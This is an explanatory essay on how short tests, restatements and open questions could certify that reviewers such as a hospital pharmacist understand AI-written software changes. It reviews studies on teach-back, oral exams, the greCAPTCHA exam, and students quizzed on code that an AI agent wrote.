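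In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example, half the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. The test-taker explains how to multiply, so the tester then needs to ask only about literature. The test-taker gets 33% of the literature questions right, and the range of plausible average scores is half as wide as it would be after the same number of mixed questions. The tester would need four times as many mixed questions to get a range that narrow. For the rate of ridiculous answers, the tester would need only about twice as many, because if the test-taker gives none in n questions, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which halves when n doubles.

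The figure of four depends on the 33%. Someone who gets all the multiplication and a third of the literature right scores two-thirds overall, and answers that are right a third of the time vary exactly as much as answers that are right two-thirds of the time. A stronger reader gains less. If Ana would get everything right in one half of the pool and 85% right in the other, each question from the other half is worth only about 2.2 mixed ones. In general, the value of each further question lies between 1/(1 − w) and 1/(1 − w)²:

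| Share of the pool the procedure covers | Value of each further question for the average score | Value for the rate of ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the safety limit) | up to 1.02 | about 1.01 |
| 10% (one topic in ten) | up to 1.23 | about 1.1 |
| 50% | up to 4 | about 2 |
| 90% | up to 100 | about 10 |

A procedure saves many questions only if it covers much of the pool. The rule about the safety limit covers 20 of Ana's 2,000 questions, so stating it would hardly shorten the test, even though it may be the most important thing for her to know.

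Suppose half of the 2,000 questions ask whether the program would block a particular order, and Ana states a rule that answers them all. She then needs to get only 60% of the other half right to reach the cut score of 80%. Six right answers in a row, on questions drawn at random from that half, would show this with 95% confidence. If she had explained nothing, she would have needed 14 in a row.

### Do people follow the rules they state?

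One question can replace many only if Ana actually uses the rule she stated. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who had language models in mind, suggest asking a model to write its procedure as code, which a tester could run. A tester can't do this with Ana, who may have memorised the rule and still answer individual questions by instinct, like the people in McDermott's research who could state that current is conserved but thought a circuit used it up.

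She would also have to apply the rule correctly every time, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham call an even more optimistic assumption. In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024) taught caregivers to give a young child a liquid medicine. The caregivers repeated the instructions in their own words and showed that they could measure the dose. Two or three days later, 93% of those who answered a survey stated the dose correctly, but 30% of those who sent a photograph of the filled syringe had measured the wrong amount. Most of the errors were tiny, and only two of the 79 caregivers were more than 10% off. Filling a syringe also takes a steady hand, so the gap between stating a rule and applying it may be smaller for a reviewer who only has to think.

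Even so, the six-question test may not be an adequate replacement when a reader makes occasional mistakes. A reader might state the rule perfectly, apply it correctly 70% of the time, and get 85% of the other questions right. Her domain score would be 77.5%, below the cut score, but she would have a 38% chance of passing the six-question test. She would have about a 3% chance of passing the 14-question test, which draws from the whole pool.

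Leyton-Brown and Shoham set an even stricter limit on ridiculous answers, about one in 2,000. If a rule covers half the domain and a person gives a ridiculous answer once in every thousand times they apply it, those errors alone reach that limit.

The hospital could check by asking Ana some of the questions her rule covers. But she would have to answer 14 in a row correctly to show that she gets at least 80% of them right, so this check would be as long as the original test.

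Finally, the examiner has to know which questions the rule covers. Suppose Ana's rule is right for most orders but wrong when the patient's weight is missing. If the examiner credits her with the whole half, no later question will expose the mistake, because the computer no longer draws from that half. The rule's coverage is easier to check for software than for most subjects. A programmer can write Ana's rule as a short program, run it on thousands of orders, and compare its results with those of the real software. Ana gets no credit for orders where the results differ. The comparison doesn't show whether she follows her rule.

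### The illusion of explanatory depth

Having to explain something can also show people that they don't understand it. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings typically fell after they wrote a step-by-step account of how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much weaker for facts, procedures such as recipes, and the plots of films.

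*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, uses experiments by Keil and his colleagues to argue that people's sense of understanding often differs from their actual understanding, and that scientists may suffer from this illusion too. A dosing program resembles a device more than a list of facts, so Ana may well overestimate how well she understands it. Four-option questions could leave the illusion intact because the options give her parts of the explanation that she would otherwise have to produce herself.

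The fall in ratings measures a change in confidence, so the hospital can't use it to judge how much anyone understands. But the hospital could still benefit from the effect without marking any answers. Before the test, it could ask each reviewer to write out how the change works, then let her reread the parts of the explanation she couldn't reconstruct.

### Patients who repeat what they heard

Hospitals already ask patients for explanations. In *teach-back*, a patient says in her own words what a nurse or doctor has just told her. The nurse or doctor corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until she gets it right. Staff have reason to check what patients understood. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which 77% of doctors believed that their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could recall it correctly.

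Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back, and 19 of them found that it helped, although only four had strong methods. In one study of 171 people with diabetes, some received education alone and others received teach-back as well. Immediately afterwards, the teach-back group remembered more than the other group, but two weeks later they did not. If Ana restates an explanation minutes after reading it, the hospital may partly be testing her short-term memory.

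Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants and found that the evidence for teach-back was strongest for safer dosing. In a 2008 trial by Yin and others, 5% of caregivers who received teach-back got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than a fifth, compared with 48% of those who didn't. In Carroll and colleagues' trial, 30% of caregivers who received teach-back as well as the usual counselling measured the wrong amount, compared with 54% of those who received only the counselling.

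However, these trials combined teach-back with plain language, pictures or demonstrations, so we can't tell how much the restating contributed. When researchers added teach-back to pictures showing how much toothpaste a child needs, it made no significant difference.

The trials also tested whether teach-back helps people, not how well a single restatement predicts what else they know. Şenol and colleagues describe the method as a check on how clearly the professional communicated, not as a test of the listener. The professional also keeps correcting the person until they succeed. In one study of 42 hospital patients with lung disease, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round and all did after two. To get evidence about Ana's reading, a hospital would have to record her first attempt, before anyone helped her.

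### How much depends on the examiner?

An oral examination goes further than a written restatement because the examiner can follow up on vague answers. But a strict examiner might fail someone whom a lenient one would pass. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields. Variation between examiners was the most common problem, and measures of their agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

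Examiners may agree on whether a candidate passes even when they give different marks. *Inter examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations* compared 773 pairs of examiners who assessed 1,546 candidates in psychiatry. The pairs agreed only moderately on the exact mark, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.5, but agreed more closely on pass or fail, with a kappa of 0.8.

The choice of topic usually causes more error in scores than the examiner's strictness does. In the intensive-care examination that Hoffman and colleagues studied, the cases accounted for about 84% of the error and the examiners' strictness for about 5%. The rest had no identified source. The true share due to strictness may be larger, because the examiners conferred before settling their marks.

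Hoffman and colleagues calculated that one case with one examiner would have a reliability of 0.25. A second examiner would raise it only to 0.27, while a second case would raise it to 0.40. So if Ana's hospital can spare two colleagues to question her, each should ask about a different topic.

Asking for free-form answers also doesn't guarantee a better test in the same amount of time. In van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's comparison, an hour of short cases with written answers had a reliability of only 0.32, about half the figure for multiple choice. A later slide by van der Vleuten (2018) gives 0.68 for an hour of short essays about cases. Each figure comes from only one study, so no format is clearly best.

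### Restating, predicting and changing

Open questions can ask for quite different things. The hospital could ask Ana to restate the rule, predict what the program will do in a new case, or change the design:

| Task | Question for Ana | What a good answer rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | In your own words, what does the safety limit apply to, and when does the program check it? | She missed the rule, or thinks it covers a whole day | She can repeat the rule without seeing its consequences |
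| Predicting | The limit for a drug is 100 mg. A doctor orders 60 mg at noon and another 60 mg five minutes later. What will the program do, and why? | She has only learned the wording | She doesn't know how to fix the problem, or wouldn't have noticed it without the question |
| Changing | How would you make the limit cover everything a patient receives in 24 hours, and what could go wrong with your change? | She knows what the program does but not how it works | She is a good programmer who understands little else about the change |

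To answer the first question, Ana has to say that the limit applies to each order separately and that the program checks it when the order arrives. She is very unlikely to guess this, but she could answer correctly by rewording a sentence from the explanation.

In the second question, the program will issue both orders, and the patient will receive 120 mg. A reader who thinks the limit covers the whole day will predict that the program blocks the second order. A reader who can recite "each order separately" but has never thought about what it means may make the same mistake. Readers have to explain their prediction, because a guess about whether the program will block the second order has an even chance of being right.

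The case must also be new. Bloom and colleagues, whom Leyton-Brown and Shoham quote, warned that students shouldn't be able to solve a test problem just by remembering a similar one from class. If the explanation already works through two orders five minutes apart, the person can predict the result by repeating the explanation.

A good answer to the third question might say that the program must look up the patient's earlier doses and add them together, and might warn about cancelled orders or doses that another ward recorded late. Such an answer is strong evidence that Ana understands how this part works. Failure is hard to interpret, because a pharmacist might understand the limit but not know how to redesign software. The hospital should therefore require this kind of answer only from people whose job includes judging or making such changes.

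### What the hospital gives up

Open questions leave less time for other topics. In Carroll and colleagues' study, staff needed about five minutes to teach and check a single medicine. If each open question also takes Ana five minutes, she can answer three in 15 minutes, covering at most three of the ten topics. In the same time, she could answer 15 random short questions, which would cover about eight topics on average.

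Suppose the hospital has an hour, enough for 12 open questions or 60 short ones. If the average correlation between short questions is 0.15, the short test has a reliability of 0.91. To match that, the open questions would need an average correlation of about 0.47. The correlation between cases in the intensive-care examination was 0.30, which would give 12 open questions a reliability of 0.84.

However, a test can be reliable but measure the wrong thing. Mazur's students, for example, solved equations without understanding the physics. Open questions may still be worth the time they take if they test knowledge that short ones miss. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested researchers on scientific papers and found that written answers distinguished authors from other readers far better than multiple-choice answers did.

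Someone also has to mark the answers, and they must know the change well enough to recognise a correct answer that nobody expected. At two minutes per answer, marking 12 answers from each of 400 reviewers would take 160 hours. Prediction questions reduce this work because a computer can run the real program and mark the predictions. A colleague then has to read Ana's reasons only when her prediction was right, to find out whether she understood the rule or was lucky.

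## How well have short tests of AI-made material worked so far?

To find out whether a hospital can trust a certificate like Ana's, researchers would have to give people a short random test on something an AI had made, certify some of them, and then use a second test or a real task to check whether they had certified the right people. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 did parts of this. Most compared groups, but one tried to judge individual researchers by asking them about their own papers.

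### Can eight questions tell who wrote a paper?

greCAPTCHA is a supervised exam for people who submit scientific papers. It is meant to check that they understand work an AI may have written for them. Payan and colleagues tried it on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly doctoral students. Each answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about a paper by other people, with the text open and 15 minutes for each. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the questions, and an automated grader gave each answer up to 100 points.

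| Type of question | Average score on own paper | On the unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the version of a claim that the paper makes (multiple choice) | 85 | 71 |
| Explain a choice that the paper doesn't justify | 37 | 15 |
| Explain a concept that the paper relies on but doesn't define | 42 | 18 |
| Name a condition in which the method would fail, and say why | 35 | 6 |
| All eight questions | 49.7 | 27.2 |

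Authors did better on average, but a conference needs to judge one person from one score. Payan and colleagues measure how well the scores allow this with the *area under the curve*. To draw the curve, they take every possible cut score and plot the share of unfamiliar-paper tests below it (correct flags) against the share of own-paper tests below it (false alarms).

The area under this curve was 0.90. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen own-paper test has a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper test, with ties counting as half. It would be 0.5 if the scores were useless and 1 if they separated the groups perfectly. There were 31 tests of each kind, which makes 961 possible pairs, and the own-paper score was higher in about 865 of them. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.98.

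The multiple-choice questions had an area of only 0.595, because people could search the text for the answer. The area for the other six questions was 0.934. Payan and colleagues recommend dropping multiple choice, but this result may not hold for Ana, whose hospital can take the explanation away before the test.

### Authors who don't understand, and readers who do

An author may not understand their own paper, and someone else may understand it well. One participant scored zero on the background questions about their own paper and acknowledged not fully understanding the statistics, which a mentor had helped with. A low score for an author like this reduces the area under the curve, even though the score accurately reflects what the person understood.

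The comparison was also easy because most participants spent little time on the unfamiliar paper. They received it a day early, but 19 of the 31 spent five minutes or less on it, including nine who didn't look at it at all. The test may therefore have mainly detected who had spent time with the paper. Someone who had an AI write a paper and then studied it for a weekend would be much harder to catch. Preparation had very different effects on two participants. One studied the unfamiliar paper with an AI for ten minutes and scored 1.3, against 51 on their own paper. Another, whose unfamiliar paper was close to their own research, spent five minutes on it and scored 50.6, against 53.1 on their own.

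Payan and colleagues also checked whether the test merely measures knowledge of a field. Sixteen people took it on an unfamiliar paper from their own field and 15 on a paper from another field, and the two groups' scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree. But a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and people tested on a paper from their own field did tend to do better on the background questions.

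To show that greCAPTCHA measures understanding, researchers would need to compare its scores with performance on another task that depends on understanding, such as finding a serious mistake in a paper's argument.

### How many people would greCAPTCHA flag wrongly?

The lowest false-alarm rate Payan and colleagues report is about 20%, so the exam would wrongly flag about one in five authors who understand their work. They point out that expert reviewers disagree about the ranking of papers more often than that. But disagreeing about which of two papers is better is quite different from suspecting that someone doesn't understand their own work.

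The number of wrong flags depends on how many people don't understand what they submit. Suppose 1,000 people take the exam, and it flags 90% of those who don't understand their paper and 20% of those who do. The 90% is an assumption, and is probably too high for people who have prepared.

| | If 5% don't understand their paper | If 30% don't |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged correctly | 45 | 270 |
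| People flagged wrongly | 190 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 81% | 34% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.7% | 5% |

When few people lack understanding, four in five flags are wrong. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the exam caught all 50 people in the first column, 190 of its 240 flags would still be wrong. Passes are much more reliable. The exam therefore suits a hospital that is most concerned about false passes, if it can re-examine everyone it flags.

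A second exam with new questions would remove many of the wrong flags. If its errors were independent of the first exam's, the share of flags that are wrong in the first column would fall from 81% to 48%. But someone who failed the first time because they type slowly or write in a second language would probably fail again for the same reason. Three authors ran out of time on their own paper and averaged 10.4. A 20% false-alarm rate implies about six wrongly flagged authors, and these three could be about half of them.

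Payan and colleagues say a poor result should not by itself count as proof of misconduct. They also think a real exam should have more questions and more time, to make the scores less variable. They didn't give anyone a second set of questions on the same paper, so nobody knows how many of the 31 would have scored similarly on a second set.

### Programmers questioned about their own code

Ana's situation is closer to that of a programmer whose AI assistant has written the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so students using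 it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, except for any snippet in the question. Nobody had told them to expect this. The students with the agent had finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they knew less about what they had submitted:

| Type of question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
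|---|---|---|
| Select the names of functions and page elements in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Choose which of two equivalent snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed in a certain way | 74% | 75% |

The second type has two options, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the students guessed whenever they didn't know, those with the agent recognised their own code only about 19% of the time, compared with 92% for the others. But recognising a snippet mostly tests memory, and the agent's users had more to remember because their main program files were about 50% longer.

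The two groups did equally well on the questions in the last row, which matter most for a reviewer like Ana because she has to predict what the program will do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how the website behaves. The first explanation doesn't fit well with the chatbot group's results, because that group did worse on these questions than on any other type. A hospital comparing the two assistants would have found no difference if it had asked only for predictions, but a huge one if it had asked only about snippets.

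Unlike Payan and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues could compare students' test scores with their performance on a later task. The students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, and all of them used the chatbot. Those who had scored higher on the questions did better, even after the researchers allowed for how good each student's first version of the game was. This is the best evidence so far that a short test on AI-made code partly predicts what people can do with it.

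The two groups still did about equally well on the later task. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent's better starting code raised its users' results by about 18 percentage points, and their weaker comprehension lowered those results by about 20. With a small direct effect added, the total difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not the level of comprehension, so the model can't prove that understanding caused the better results. Students who understood their code may have done better because they were also more careful or more interested.

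The experiment supports the claim that this agent left students, as a group, knowing less about their code than this chatbot did, but it doesn't show that 12 questions can certify an individual student. If the average correlation between the questions were 0.15, the figure we used for Ana's questions, the test would have a reliability of 0.68. Balepur and colleagues say their question differs from the one in Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study, which they cite as evidence that AI assistance can harm the learning of new skills. Someone can understand one program without learning a skill they can use on the next.

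### Can an AI write the questions?

Both tests depended on questions that a language model wrote for each person, since nobody could have prepared questions in advance for every paper and every student's code. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) cites a review that found little evidence on how valid or reliable machine-written assessments are when institutions use them.

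Balepur and colleagues made the task easier for the model. For the questions about what code does, people wrote the templates and the model filled in the details. For the questions about what the code contained, the right answers came directly from the student's files, and the model only had to invent wrong options. The researchers then checked the results:

- **Correct answers.** In the questions that asked students to select names from their code, the listed answers were accurate 94% to 100% of the time. The snippet questions passed the same check 98% to 100% of the time.
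- **Clues in the wording.** Two students answered 12 trial questions without seeing the code. They got 38% right, when guessing would have given 50%, so the wording didn't give the answers away.
- **Fairness between groups.** The researchers compared questions for the two groups side by side and saw no difference in difficulty or style.

These checks show that the questions were accurate, but not that they covered what a programmer most needs to know. The checks would also work less well for Ana's pool, because a model writing questions about why the safety limit exists can't copy the answers from a file.

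The open questions in greCAPTCHA were more ambitious and had more problems. The model had instructions to avoid questions a person could answer by looking in the paper, and to give no marks for answers that would fit any study, such as that the sample was small. Even so, 21 of the 31 participants mentioned unclear wording, and three got questions about work a co-author had done.

The marking caused the most complaints. Twenty-three people didn't know how much detail the grader expected. Sixteen disagreed with some of its decisions, and eight agreed with some. One researcher lost marks when explaining something they had invented. Payan and colleagues suggest stating the expected level of detail at the start and giving credit for correct answers that the marking scheme doesn't cover. They blame the false alarms mainly on the marking scheme rather than the questions.

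Sixteen participants also thought some of the questions were irrelevant. One said that almost nobody else could have answered a question about an algorithm, but that the detail didn't matter to the paper's conclusions. Such questions are useful for identifying an author, but they would be a poor choice for Ana's hospital, which doesn't need her to know obscure details of the change. If it picked the questions that best distinguished people who had worked on the program from everyone else, its test might have very little to do with patient safety.

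### Readers who had to apply what they had read

In the remaining experiments, people read an explanation and then applied it to cases they hadn't seen. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, found that asking an AI whether an explanation is good can be misleading. They had language models write explanations to teach people an efficient way to find a fault, which is to choose the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. They used the same method to produce explanations for two earlier experiments, one on a game and one on sorting. Three models, two of which had helped to write the explanations, rated the new game and sorting explanations above the hand-written templates from the earlier experiments, although those templates had helped people learn.

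The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Some learned from examples and feedback alone, some also read the machine-written explanations, and some read short explanations by experts. Each person answered 15 questions, five each on electric circuits, water pipes and searching a sorted list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics.

This doesn't prove that the explanations were useless, because luck spreads out the scores on short tests and also makes group comparisons less sensitive. If five questions have an average correlation of 0.15, their combined reliability is 0.47, and a true advantage of half a standard deviation shrinks to about a third of a standard deviation in the test scores. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, the researchers would miss such an advantage more often than not.

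In a further analysis, the experts' short explanations did help people who had started well, at least on the circuits, but the machine-written ones didn't. However, the researchers sorted people into strong and weak starters by their result on a single trial, which is very unreliable. They also looked at several subgroups, which makes a chance difference more likely. The models that wrote and rated the explanations included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

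### When 20 questions are about one rule

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people a much narrower task. Each person saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight to show which part of each line had decided its class. A peak in that part meant one class and a valley meant the other, but the researchers didn't tell people this rule. After 20 practice cases with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision in 20 new ones.

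For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting partly off the region that mattered. Average accuracy fell from 69% with fully correct highlighting to about 53%, barely better than guessing, with 55% correct highlighting. The comparison between fully correct and 85% correct highlighting was inconclusive.

Baer and colleagues don't give a reliability for their test, but we can estimate it from their averages and standard deviations with a version of alpha that treats all questions as equally hard. If m is the average share of right answers, s the standard deviation of people's shares and n the number of questions, then:

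R = n/(n − 1) × (1 − m(1 − m)/(n × s²))

| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 23.7 points | 0.85 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 0.67 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 0.29 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 0.21 |

The same 20-question format was reliable in the first group because some people had worked out the rule and others hadn't. In the last group almost everyone was guessing, and blind guessing alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 points.

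The first group is also the only one in these experiments whose test results support fairly definite conclusions about individuals. Of its 51 members, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 cases right, which a guesser would do less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of the 23 must have learned something. Twenty questions were enough to show this because they all tested one rule. If Ana's hospital spread 20 questions over ten topics, it would have only two on each.

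Only 12 of those 23 people could say what the rule was. Nine described a wrong one, and two saw no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without understanding it, or found the rule hard to put into words. Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly, 12 reached 16 right answers. Here, being able to state the rule was better evidence of being able to use it than the reverse.

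People judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with the worst highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlighting. Balepur's students, who had worked on the code and seen whether it ran, judged themselves more accurately, and their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores.

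### Knowing what an explanation doesn't say

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether readers notice the limits of an explanation. In their online experiment, 316 people learned why an AI had given certain scores to applicants for a higher credit limit. Some saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score. Others saw a curve of how the score would change if one fact changed. Everyone then answered ten questions. The explanation contained the answers to only four, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

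Before the test, one group had only a short note about what the explanation showed. A second group could ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the explanation couldn't answer one. In the third group, the chatbot also gave them another explanation that could. Nobody had a chatbot during the test.

| Help before the test | Answerable questions right (chart) | Unanswerable questions right (chart) | Unanswerable questions right (curve) |
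|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot also offers another explanation | 80% | 66% | 61% |

Readers with only a note usually understood what was on the chart, but when the chart didn't contain an answer, they tended to invent one. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose with the chatbots, which suggests that the chatbots didn't simply teach people to say "cannot tell" more often. People who did that indiscriminately would have gotten more of those questions wrong.

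Like most of the other experiments, Xuan and colleagues' study compares groups. They can say that the chatbot helped, but ten questions, four of one kind and six of the other, are too few to certify that an individual reader understood both.

The result matters for how a hospital writes its pool, because the average reader of the chart would have scored 68% on a test with only answerable questions and 29% on one with only unanswerable questions. If Ana's explanation never mentions patients whose weight is missing, the hospital could ask what the program does for them and include "the explanation doesn't say" as an option. A reader who chooses it knows that she has to look at the code. But someone would have to notice the gap first, and even a few such questions may teach reviewers to pick that option whenever they are unsure.

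### Checks before anyone accepts the code

Some software projects already expect people to understand AI-written code before they submit it. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution rules of 1,000 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require people to disclose them, and 74% (88 projects, or about 9% of the 1,000) require a human in the loop.

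The rules differ in how much they require of that human. The Ghostty project, which makes a terminal program, tells people not to contribute unless they can explain their changes, and how those changes affect the rest of the system, without AI. The Docusaurus project, which makes a tool for building websites, says contributors should be able to explain every line. Other projects say only that a person remains responsible for the code.

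These are mostly standards for contributors to apply to themselves. They don't specify how many questions a maintainer should ask, how to choose them, or what counts as a good enough answer. A maintainer who asks questions in a written online discussion can't tell whether the contributor or an AI wrote the answers. Payan and colleagues avoided this problem by having people take the exam in person, which few volunteer projects could arrange.

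Companies are discussing similar ideas. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other sources in which programmers describe losing track of how their own systems work. To prevent this, the programmers propose smaller changes, written records of why the team made each decision, and "comprehension gates", or checks on understanding. The review describes what practitioners think, based on sources that range from single anecdotes to reflections on whole organisations, so it can show that people want such checks but not whether they work.

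The evidence that the problem is real is stronger. It includes Balepur and colleagues' results and a controlled study by Alakmeh and others, cited by Tavantzis and colleagues. In that study, people who relied on AI completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done. Working code is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands it. But a check could still fail if its questions were poor, if people memorised a summary to pass it, or if it mostly delayed those who already understood. One of Payan's participants similarly thought greCAPTCHA would create extra work for conscientious researchers without stopping the others.

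A rule can also be useful without measuring anything accurately. Another participant said they would have to care a lot about a conference to take a half-hour test for it, and thought this might be a good thing because conferences get too many submissions. A project overwhelmed by careless contributions might get the same benefit from any requirement that takes time. It would receive fewer contributions but couldn't conclude that the remaining contributors understood their code.

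To find out whether a check prevents mistakes, a company could apply it to a random half of its code changes and count the serious faults later found in each half. If 10% of unchecked changes had a serious fault and the check cut that to 5%, the company would need about 430 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could reach that number quickly, but Ana's hospital might never make that many changes to its dosing program.
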